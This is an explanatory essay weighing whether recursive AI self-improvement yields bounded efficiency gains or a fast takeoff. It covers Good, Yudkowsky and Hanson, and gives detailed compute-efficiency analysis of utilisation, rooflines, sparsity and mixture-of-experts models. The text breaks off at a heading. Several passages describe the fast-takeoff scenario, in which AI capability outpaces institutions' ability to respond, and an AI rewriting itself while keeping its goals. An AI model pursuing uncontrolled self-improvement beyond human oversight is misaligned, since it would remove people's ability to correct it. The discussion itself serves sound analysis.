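# Recursive self-improvement in AI: limited efficiency gains or fast takeoff?

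## What are the two views of AI that improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help more. Some of this feedback already exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models now write most of its code. People disagree about where the feedback leads.

On the bounded-speedup view, self-improvement mostly removes waste in computation, such as idle chips, unnecessary arithmetic, and numbers more precise than the task requires. Waste is finite, so the gains stop at some limited multiple. On the other view, AI systems can also do the research that yields better algorithms and training data, and each improvement to these systems speeds up the search for the next one. Progress could then become too fast for any institution to respond to. Some people treat that outcome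 as a black swan, Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event outside normal expectation.

### Training, inference and effective compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. To train a language model, a company runs a program that feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this through trillions of words. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and the weights normally stay fixed while it runs.

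Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so researchers measure them in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb, for a network that uses all its weights on every input, is that training takes six operations per weight per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and inference takes two. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and about 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it later writes. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would finish the training in a week at their peak rate, which they never sustain in practice. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that does useful work for the model, and the unused share is the clearest example of the waste that people who hold the bounded-speedup view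 have in mind.

Better algorithms reduce the operation count itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given capability level. In their example, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 led to a 700-fold reduction in the training computation needed for a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

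Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this efficiency, measured against a fixed reference year. A company that used ten times as many operations in 2026 as in 2019 would have 7,000 times the effective compute. This assumes that the GPT-2 factor applies to much larger models and to abilities other than predicting text, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a fuller accounting would have to check both assumptions. Because the multiples get large, people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a factor of 700 is a little under three orders of magnitude. Much of the dispute about RSI is about how many more orders of magnitude of efficiency can be gained from software, and how fast AI systems could find them.

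### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought this was desirable and even urgent, and the article opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

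Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs a better machine has taken one step, but an explosion requires the steps to continue without slowing down. The design problem might get harder faster than the designer gets better. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (cited in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Nobody has shown that this holds. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection to Good, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop.

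Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. He was thinking of a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. It would read its own source code more skilfully than its programmers could and fix the flaws it found, and the improved version would then find more flaws to fix.

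Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that AI that improves itself should behave unlike earlier progress. Investing the same sum in bonds every year produces steady growth, while reinvesting the returns produces compound growth. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved technology, but the process making the improvements stayed roughly constant in both cases. In an AI that rewrites itself, that process would improve too. Yudkowsky expected such an AI either to "peter out rapidly" or to "go FOOM", because improvement at a pace humans could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Slow self-improvement could also become fast, for instance if the AI gained access to thousands of times more computers. He expected the largest jump once the AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do.

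Commenters under the post criticized a weak point in Yudkowsky's argument. He had written that no mathematics could predict the trajectory, yet he ruled out a takeoff of moderate speed. Yudkowsky replied that someone who can't predict where an asteroid will go can still know that a particular keyhole in space is small, and that the human timescale is likewise a narrow band among all the possible ones. This seems a fair answer for a process with no prior connection to human timescales. But as one commenter answered, AI development does have such a connection, because humans do all the early work and continue to build the parts for some time afterwards.

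The economist Robin Hanson argued the other side in a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement "usually run out quickly". He counted at most three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which a small team cannot supply. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depends on how directly such a process's output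 feeds back into it, and that the feedback in Engelbart's project was too weak.

### Why a neural network is not a seed AI

One comment under *Hard Takeoff* has held up very well. Its writer suspected that a real AI's working code would be small and already optimised by humans, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients. Rewriting the code would then gain little. Reorganising the coefficients would require understanding the whole network, and the AI might lack that understanding as much as its makers did.

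That is roughly how things turned out, since a language model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Writers on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, later discussed what this means for RSI. A seed AI has to understand its own source code and be able to overhaul it safely. A trained network is not divided into clear modules as ordinary software is, and checking that a change to the weights preserves some property, such as the system's goals, may be about as complicated as the weights themselves. A network can instead help people train a successor, but each round of improvement then needs a large training run, which takes months and costs a great deal. Some forum writers have concluded that people who believed in a fast takeoff *because* of the seed AI should believe in it less.

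I think it is right that they should, on that evidence alone.

 

The objection rules out only one mechanism. The 2008 commenter acknowledged that an AI could still build a better next-generation AI, though this might not count as "self"-improvement. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "easy RSI" when AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In "hard RSI", an AI changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, complains that people now use one phrase for both, although the difference changes some of the key consequences. Hard RSI could be faster, because an AI that rewrites its own program doesn't need a training run to produce a successor. An AI that trains a new network also faces the same problem its makers faced, of getting that network to have the right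 goals.

### The bounded-speedup view

This view has no founding text. Some of its clearest statements sit in comment threads on LessWrong, where people argue as engineers. If an AI cannot safely edit its own cognition, one commenter reasoned, the safest changes left to it are performance and parallelisation fixes: faster matrix multiplication, better use of a chip's fast memory, a better division of work between chips. There are probably many of these, and they could level off quickly. (The same commenter still thought a fast takeoff possible, through an AI that builds itself ever better tools, but less likely and almost certainly slower.)

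Another commenter, who works on inference software, roughly estimated the limit on efficiency gains. Sparsity, which means skipping part of a model's weights or computations for a given input, might improve efficiency by a factor of ten. Quantisation, which means storing and computing numbers with fewer bits, would bring the total to about a factor of 100. The commenter compared this with the steam engine. The earliest engines turned about 0.5% of their fuel's energy into work, and no engine can exceed 100%, so two centuries of engineering could not have improved efficiency by more than a factor of 200.

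The reply in that thread is that conservation of energy sets the limit for engines, but no known theory sets a minimum amount of computation for intelligence. General intelligence is a level of competence, and there may be very different ways of reaching it that tuning an existing model would never uncover. So the engineers' bound is a good argument for a limit on how much faster the same model can run, but a much weaker argument for a limit on how good a different model could be on the same chips.

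The AI researcher Nathan Lambert defends a broader version in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Lambert grants that AI will automate much of the engineering and the more routine model research. Higher utilisation and better infrastructure then become "fixed improvements" in the rate and scale of experiments, which make research faster without making it accelerate. Lambert expects friction to cancel out the remaining gains because the research that AI can automate is too narrow, each additional agent adds less than the one before, and humans still decide who gets the computers. Lambert therefore expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* relies on a different premise, that improvements become harder to find as AI gets better. These arguments are independent, so refuting the hundredfold estimate would leave Lambert's position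 largely intact.

Specialists disagree about how much waste there is. On a podcast hosted by Turck (2026), *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued that physical limits, such as the time and energy needed to move data through memory, constrain progress. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, argued that today's systems leave a massive amount of performance unused.

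### The fast-takeoff view

In the modern fast-takeoff view, AI speeds up its own improvement by doing the work of AI researchers, and no program has to rewrite itself. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run many copies of such an AI to look for better algorithms. Those algorithms would let the same chips run more copies, or cleverer ones, which would look for further improvements. According to Cunningham, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson named this a "software intelligence explosion" in 2025. The focus on software matters because a new algorithm can go into the next training run, while chip factories take years to build. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and a limit on utilisation would not by itself stop it.

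Anthropic, which develops Claude, expects the gains from using AI in AI research to compound. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic says Claude is good at this kind of work, so even if it never learns to choose research directions well, each human can steer far more work than before. The company is using its own data to describe its own product, which is a reason for some caution. It does not present full automation as inevitable, and one of the futures it describes has progress stalling, though it considers that unlikely.

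Here, a "fast takeoff" means a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within hours to months, too quick for institutions to respond. This is close to the definition in the LessWrong wiki's entry *ai takeoff*, which gives a timescale of minutes, days or months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018, under which takeoff is fast if world output doubles within one year before it has completed any doubling over four years. Other writers use "software intelligence explosion" to mean several years of AI progress happening in one. That would be an enormous change, but it might not be a fast takeoff as defined here. Evidence that AI research is speeding up therefore only partly supports the fast-takeoff view.

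### What counts as RSI, and what counts as superhuman

Some of the quarrel over whether RSI has begun is a quarrel over words. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, sorted the current uses into three:

- *Any feedback* from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. METR's researchers attribute this use to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. The programmer Simon Willison has a similar gloss, "when AI systems help train their successors", on Willison's weblog (2026).
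- *Self-sustaining acceleration*, where the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Lambert uses the term this way.
- *Full autonomy*, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. This is Anthropic's definition, and in *When AI builds itself* the company wrote that "we are not there yet".

RSI here means feedback of any strength, with or without humans in the loop, which is the widest sense of the term. RSI in this sense is plainly happening, but how strong it is remains an open question. Narrower senses require full automation or accelerating progress, and either can occur without the other. A fully automated laboratory could run into diminishing returns and slow down, while a laboratory full of people could accelerate because their tools keep improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for claims about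 RSI: improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. A rising share of AI-written code does not by itself show that this is happening.

"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. Here it means better than the best humans across nearly all cognitive work, and no system of late 2026 meets that standard. But AI is already superhuman in some fields, and has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Its abilities are just as uneven within AI research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. But Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and Lambert describes today's agents as something like a cross between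 a genius and a five-year-old. Self-improvement depends less on average ability across all human work than on the particular skills AI research requires, and AI is already far ahead of humans in some of these, including speeding up training code.

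## How much faster could the same chips run?

The usual measure of utilisation is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × operations the model needs per token) ÷ (peak operations per second of all the chips)

MFU counts only the operations that the model itself requires. Programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, which keeps the chip busy without raising MFU. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" shown on an ordinary monitoring screen. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops when moving data is the bottleneck.

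For example, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per training token, by the rule of six operations per weight. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives a training speed of 7,700 tokens a second on each H100. That is 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴. The reported MFU is higher, at roughly 43%, probably because the team also counted attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others.

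### Where the time goes

A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips share the work and exchange partial results over a network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of this traffic at 10 to 15% for 64 chips under one common scheme. Running a 512-chip job on chips scattered at random around a cluster can make it two to three times slower.

Engineers also often give successive layers of the network to successive chips, as on an assembly line. In training, each batch goes forwards through all the layers, then backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. The last chips are idle at the start, before the work reaches them, and at the end, when it has gone back to the first chips. The first chips wait in between. The guide estimates that these pipeline gaps take up 15 to 25% of the time with four stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek did better when it trained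 DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* a gap of 2.06 seconds in a step of 19.93 seconds, or about 10%. But up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip were busy with communication.

Training runs also lose time to failures. Reflection AI trained its model Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and the job had to recover 103 times. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a typical restart took about an hour, much of it spent getting back to full speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that the final model kept, although the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. Several fixes raised the share from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run. MFU doesn't count this lost time, so a full estimate of efficiency has to multiply MFU by the share of time spent on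 steps that were kept.

Some waste comes from oversight. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a team at Nvidia that was training a robot model on 256 H100s. Someone had left a debugging option on in the shared code, which made the chips wait for extra checks every time they communicated. Removing the option raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

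### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Time is also lost within a single chip because it has to fetch the weights from memory next to the arithmetic units before it can use them. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it can read only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second. A program therefore has to do about 295 operations on each byte it reads to keep the arithmetic units busy.

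A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does per byte moved. The roofline model, which *GQLA* (2026) credits to Williams and colleagues in 2009, uses it to give the highest speed the program can reach:

attainable speed = the smaller of (intensity × memory bandwidth) and (peak speed)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this line rises until 295 operations per byte and then stays flat. Below that intensity, a program is memory-bound, so more bandwidth or less data to move would speed it up, but faster arithmetic would not. Above it, the program is compute-bound and limited by the chip's peak speed.

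Almost all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. If a chip multiplies a batch of B tokens, each a list of D numbers, by a table of D × F weights, it does 2 × B × D × F operations. At two bytes per weight, it reads 2 × D × F bytes of weights, and for small batches the inputs and outputs add little to that. Its intensity is therefore about B operations per byte. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model by researchers at Google DeepMind, calculates that an H100 needs a batch of roughly 300 tokens to become compute-bound. Training easily exceeds this, since a batch of two million tokens split across 128 chips gives each chip about 16,000.

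Keeping a chip's arithmetic units busy is harder during inference, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this step at one to two operations per byte of data moved to or from memory. From the A100 to its successor, the H100, arithmetic speed increased more than memory bandwidth did, so bandwidth now limits more of this work.

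### One user and many users

When a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, runs on one H100, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes for each new token. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes 21 milliseconds, which allows at most about 48 tokens a second. Each token takes two operations per weight, so at that rate the chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹² operations a second, or 0.7% of its peak.

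The remedy is to batch users together, so that if 30 are waiting for their next token, the chip can read each weight once and use it 30 times. Counting only memory reads for the weights, the time per token stays at 21 milliseconds until about 150 users share the chip, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The chip then produces about 7,000 tokens a second in total. Beyond that, it is compute-bound, and adding users slows everyone down without raising the total. With 300 users, each would get about 24 tokens a second.

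Memory becomes the limit well before that. For each conversation, the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a cache, which it rereads to generate each new token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) therefore gives the minimum time per token as the bytes of weights plus the bytes of cache, divided by the memory bandwidth. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache read per user. Zhao and colleagues put the cache at about 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of about the right size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave room for about 30,000 tokens of cache, or 30 users with 1,000 tokens each.

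With those 30 users, the chip reads about 80 gigabytes per step, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user gets 42 tokens a second instead of 48, but the total rises from 48 to about 1,260 and utilisation rises to 18%. Raising utilisation further requires spreading the model over more chips, which adds network delay. For DeepSeek-V3, with about 32 tokens per chip at a time, Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication over an ordinary fast network limits each user to 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips compute. A much faster network would raise the limit to about 1,200 in theory.

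A company that uses AI systems as researchers faces the same choice. Many copies working in parallel can share a batch, so better utilisation can increase the number of researchers far more easily than their speed.

### What training runs achieve

Utilisation is much higher in training than in serving users, because nobody is waiting for the next token and teams can use huge batches. In 2022, Google reported 46% for its PaLM model and 21% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

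There has been no steady rise since. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are near the top of the recent range. DeepSeek-V3 has two values because one counts attention to later tokens, which the model never uses. Developers of training software reach similar rates. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 858 × 10¹² useful operations a second on each Nvidia B300, for a model with 1.2 trillion weights. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives 368 × 10¹² for DeepSeek-V3 on an H100. Beam and the model in *EngGPT2* (2026), which trained on up to 512 chips, reached only about half the best runs' share of peak.

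| Source | Training run | Utilisation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 7 billion weights, H100 | 43% | 2.3-fold |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 39–44% | 2.3- to 2.6-fold |
| Tao and colleagues | 1.2 trillion weights, B300 | 38% | 2.6-fold |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3, H100 | 37% | 2.7-fold |
| Pedersen and colleagues | mean of 608 Nvidia research jobs, H100 | 25% | 4.0-fold |
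| *Beam Model Technical Report* | main training stage, steady running | 21% | 4.8-fold |
| *EngGPT2* | main training stage, average | 21% | 4.8-fold |

Utilization is lower in later stages of training. EngGPT2 fell to about 8% in the middle stage and stayed well below 10% in the last one. Beam fell to 7.7% when it trained on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. That figure understates the useful work, because Reflection's formula leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text.

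These percentages are not directly comparable. Most are measured against the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek and Ai2 did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, their figures would be about 20%. Some figures are also wrong. For one 288-chip job at Nvidia, the software calculated 54% but counters on the chips measured 26%, because the software had counted about three times as much arithmetic as the model needed.

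Utilisation is low partly because many recent models are sparse, using only a few of their weights for each token. The chips must still store and update all the weights. In early tests at Ai2, adding weights slowed training even though the useful arithmetic per token barely changed. Sparsity can still save more training time than the lower utilisation loses, so an engineer who gives it up to raise MFU may take longer to train an equally good model.

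### The bound and Amdahl's law

A run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times faster (100 ÷ 40) on the same chips if it performs the same arithmetic. This limit is the strongest case for the bounded-speedup view, and it holds however intelligent the system optimising the run is.

The practical limit is lower. How To Scale Your Model notes that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their stated peak, so the 40% run could be at most about twice as fast. H100s fall short partly because power limits slow their clocks. When Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one very large multiplication, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, while the stated peak assumes 1,830.

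Less efficient runs have more to gain. Beam averaged 18% of peak over all the steps it executed, including the slow ones after restarts, and 77% of the time went into steps that counted. Together, these give about 14% of peak for the whole period, so perfect use would have been about seven times faster. Nvidia's own fleet averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35 to 50% that its engineers consider healthy, so reaching that range would give it roughly a twofold gain. Algorithmic progress on the GPT-2 measure ran at about 2.5-fold a year, so taking a good training run from 40% to 100% would be a one-time gain equal to about one year of that progress.

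A single fix gains even less. The computer designer Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a part takes a share p of the total and becomes s times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. *EfficientRollout* (2026) finds that nearly 70% of the time goes into generating the attempts, token by token. If an AI system made that step ten times faster, the whole job would take 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the old time, making it about 2.7 times faster. Even if the step took no time at all, the job would be only about 3.3 times faster.

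Amdahl's law limits the speedup from each fix, but engineers (or AI systems) can then work on the remaining 30%, so I think people sometimes rely on the law too heavily. The chip's peak performance limits the total speedup from all the fixes.

Much larger gains happen when the original program is less efficient. *There's plenty of room at the Top*, a 2020 paper by Charles Leiserson of MIT and several colleagues, argued that better software could replace some of the progress that chips no longer deliver. Its example was multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core machine. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same method in C was 47 times faster. Using all the cores, keeping data in fast memory, and using instructions that handle several numbers at once cut the time to 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python program.

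That program ran at about 40% of the machine's peak, so after a 60,000-fold gain, at most another 2.5-fold remained. AI training starts near that level because its programs have long called carefully tuned routines for matrix multiplication. By the same reasoning, the code that Claude Mythos Preview sped up by an average of 52-fold on Anthropic's test must have started below 2% of peak, unless Claude also reduced the amount of arithmetic or its precision.

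### When the computation itself changes

Programmers can also speed up a program by changing the computation it performs. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard example. Attention produces a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 10,000 tokens yields a table of 100 million scores. Earlier programs wrote this table to the chip's main memory, read it back to turn the scores into proportions, wrote the result, and read it again. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It keeps running totals so that the proportions are still correct, and it never writes the full table to main memory. It recomputes the scores when they are needed again during training.

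The new method gives the same output apart from rounding. In the paper's test on an A100, it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although it did more arithmetic. An engineer who assumed the old memory traffic was unavoidable would have concluded that attention was already close to its speed limit, when it could run almost six times faster.

FlashAttention's speedup is consistent with the roofline model. Raising the arithmetic intensity of attention moved it up the sloped part of the roofline, but the chip's peak compute rate stayed the same. The limit on a memory-bound program is much less firm than the compute-bound limit, because it applies to one way of doing the computation and someone may find another.

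Programs tuned for one chip can also run inefficiently on the next. FlashAttention-2, the 2023 version, reached up to 73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the newer H100, whose new features it did not use. FlashAttention-3 raised the H100 figure to as much as 75% in 2024. An AI system that tunes such programs would therefore have work to do with every generation of hardware, but each round would mostly recover speed that the new chip was already capable of.

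Changes to the model go further, because they alter how much data or arithmetic an answer needs. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A small extra module also predicts one token further ahead, and the main model checks that prediction in the same pass that produces its next token. Zhao and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of these predictions were right and that the model generated text 1.8 times as fast. With the same gain, the 70-billion-weight model on one H100 could generate about 86 tokens a second for a single user instead of 48, with no increase in memory bandwidth.

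## How much can sparsity and quantisation save?

The utilisation ceiling limits speedups only while the model's arithmetic stays the same. Sparsity cuts the number of multiplications a model does for each token, and quantisation reduces the work in each multiplication, so both can speed up a chip that is already fully busy. Both also change what the model computes, which may make it worse, so a fair measure of either technique has to compare models that are equally good.

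### Why zeros are hard to skip

The oldest form of sparsity is pruning. Engineers take a trained network, replace the weights closest to zero with zeros, and usually train it a little longer so the remaining weights can adjust. If 90% of the weights are zero, the network in theory needs only a tenth of the multiplications.

Current chips waste most of that saving. Nvidia's chips do nearly all their AI arithmetic in matrix units, which multiply solid blocks of numbers in one step, and a zero inside a block takes as long as any other number. To skip zeros scattered at random, a program has to store the position of every remaining weight, fetch the matching inputs from all over memory, and use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. On an H100, those are about seven times slower than the matrix units for 16-bit numbers. Pruning 90% of the weights would make the multiplication at most about 1.4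 times faster, even ignoring the scattered memory reads, and a network with 80% zeros would run slower than the full one. Storing the positions also reduces the memory saving. If each remaining 16-bit weight needs a 16-bit position, the 90% pruned network takes up a fifth of its original space instead of a tenth.

Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have supported a pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights plus two bits each for their positions. For 16-bit weights, this takes 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of 44%. The chip's matrix units skip the zeros, which halves the arithmetic. The speedup can't exceed twofold, though, and removing half of a network's weights usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

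Pruning on these chips therefore cannot produce the tenfold gain that the LessWrong commenter expected from sparsity. A chip built for irregular sparsity might get closer, but someone would have to design and manufacture it, so an AI system that improves only software could not get that gain.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Large language models now mostly get their sparsity from mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. Most of these weights are in feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after the attention step. An MoE model replaces each of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token.

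The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a router that scores each of 256 experts, runs the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. A shared expert also processes every token. Each expert is a solid block of weights, so the matrix units can process it efficiently. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips wait for the chip that holds it. DeepSeek therefore adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing the eight, and after every training step it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

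DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, or one in 18. By the rule of six operations per weight, training takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 4.0 × 10¹². Models have become sparser over time. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, used 13 billion of its 46.7 billion weights for each token, or more than one in four.

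This sparsity reduces only the arithmetic. All 671 billion weights must stay in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per weight, they require nine H100s, while a dense model with 37 billion weights fits on one.

Sparsity increases communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips during training, so each token's intermediate results had to travel to the chosen experts and back. This communication took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the schedule to make the two overlap. They also limited each token to using experts on four machines.

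Sparsity also makes it harder to use the chips fully. An H100 needs a batch of roughly 300 tokens per block of weights before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. If each token goes to eight of 256 experts, each expert receives one token in 32 on average, so the whole batch must contain about 9,600 tokens. Training batches are far larger, but a service with few users may never reach that size.

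### Why a ratio of 18 is not an 18-fold gain

The factor of 18 compares DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model of 671 billion weights, and that dense model would be better. It would apply all its weights to every token, and every weight would learn from all the training text, while an average expert in DeepSeek-V3 learns from one token in 32. The useful comparison is with a dense model that reaches the same loss (the error in predicting text, which training tries to reduce):

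gain = training computation of the dense model ÷ training computation of the MoE model, at equal loss

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured this gain at the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained more than 300 models, fitted a formula to the results, and tested it on a pair of larger models. The MoE model had 17.5 billion weights and used 0.85 billion per token, while the dense model had 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the MoE model was slightly better and had used about a seventh of the computation. That sevenfold gain was smaller than the ratio of its total weights to those used per token, which was about 20. An earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion weights, 2.8 billion of them active, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of 2.5 from a ratio of nearly six.

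*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate of about twofold, based on earlier literature. It covers methods up to 2023, when models like Mixtral were much less sparse than later ones, so its estimate is compatible with the sevenfold figure. If the sevenfold gain carried over to DeepSeek-V3, that model would be as good as a dense model with about 260 billion weights, but nobody has trained such a dense model to check.

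The gain also depends on the size of the training run. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 20 million active weights did worse than dense ones after 400 million tokens of training, but better after 2 billion. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage grows with training compute, at least up to the 3 × 10²⁰ operations of their main experiments. An influential 2022 study concluded that the advantage disappears above a certain model size, but the researchers trained every model on the same amount of text.

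If the advantage does keep growing, MoE is more than a one-time saving, because larger training runs save a larger multiple of compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants and leave its exponents unchanged. A better constant saves the same multiple at every scale, as the bounded-speedup view would predict, while a better exponent saves a larger multiple as budgets grow. The published experiments are too small to show which holds at frontier scale.

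### From operations to hours

Sparse models look more efficient when compared by number of operations than by time taken. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted their own scaling law at Amazon and found that, for a fixed number of operations, the sparsest model was always the best, up to the limit of their data at 98.5% inactive weights. They then calculated how long each design would take on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The sparsest would take 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse, because the chips would spend more time on communication and on multiplications too small to use them fully. Splitting the experts into smaller pieces also lowered the loss, but raised the time per operation up to 2.66-fold.

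Companies pay for chip-hours, so the best design for a real cluster is less sparse than the best design by operation count alone. For 32 chips running for five days, Sarkar and colleagues found the lowest predicted loss at an intermediate sparsity. If the 1.7-fold slowdown applied to Ant Group's sevenfold gain, about a fourfold gain would remain. This estimate is rough because Sarkar and colleagues measured the slowdown against a less sparse MoE model, not a dense one.

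Memory also limits how much sparsity can save. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained over 280 models and calculated the best number of experts for a model that must fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. The best number was at least 32 with a training budget of 10²¹ operations, 16 at 10²² and eight at 10²³. At 10²⁴, a dense model was best, because the model needed all the memory for weights it would use on every token. Eight such chips could still hold a 16-expert model at that budget. MoE models also need more training text. At 10²² operations, the best dense model was trained on 89 billion tokens and the best 32-expert model on 137 billion.

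### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

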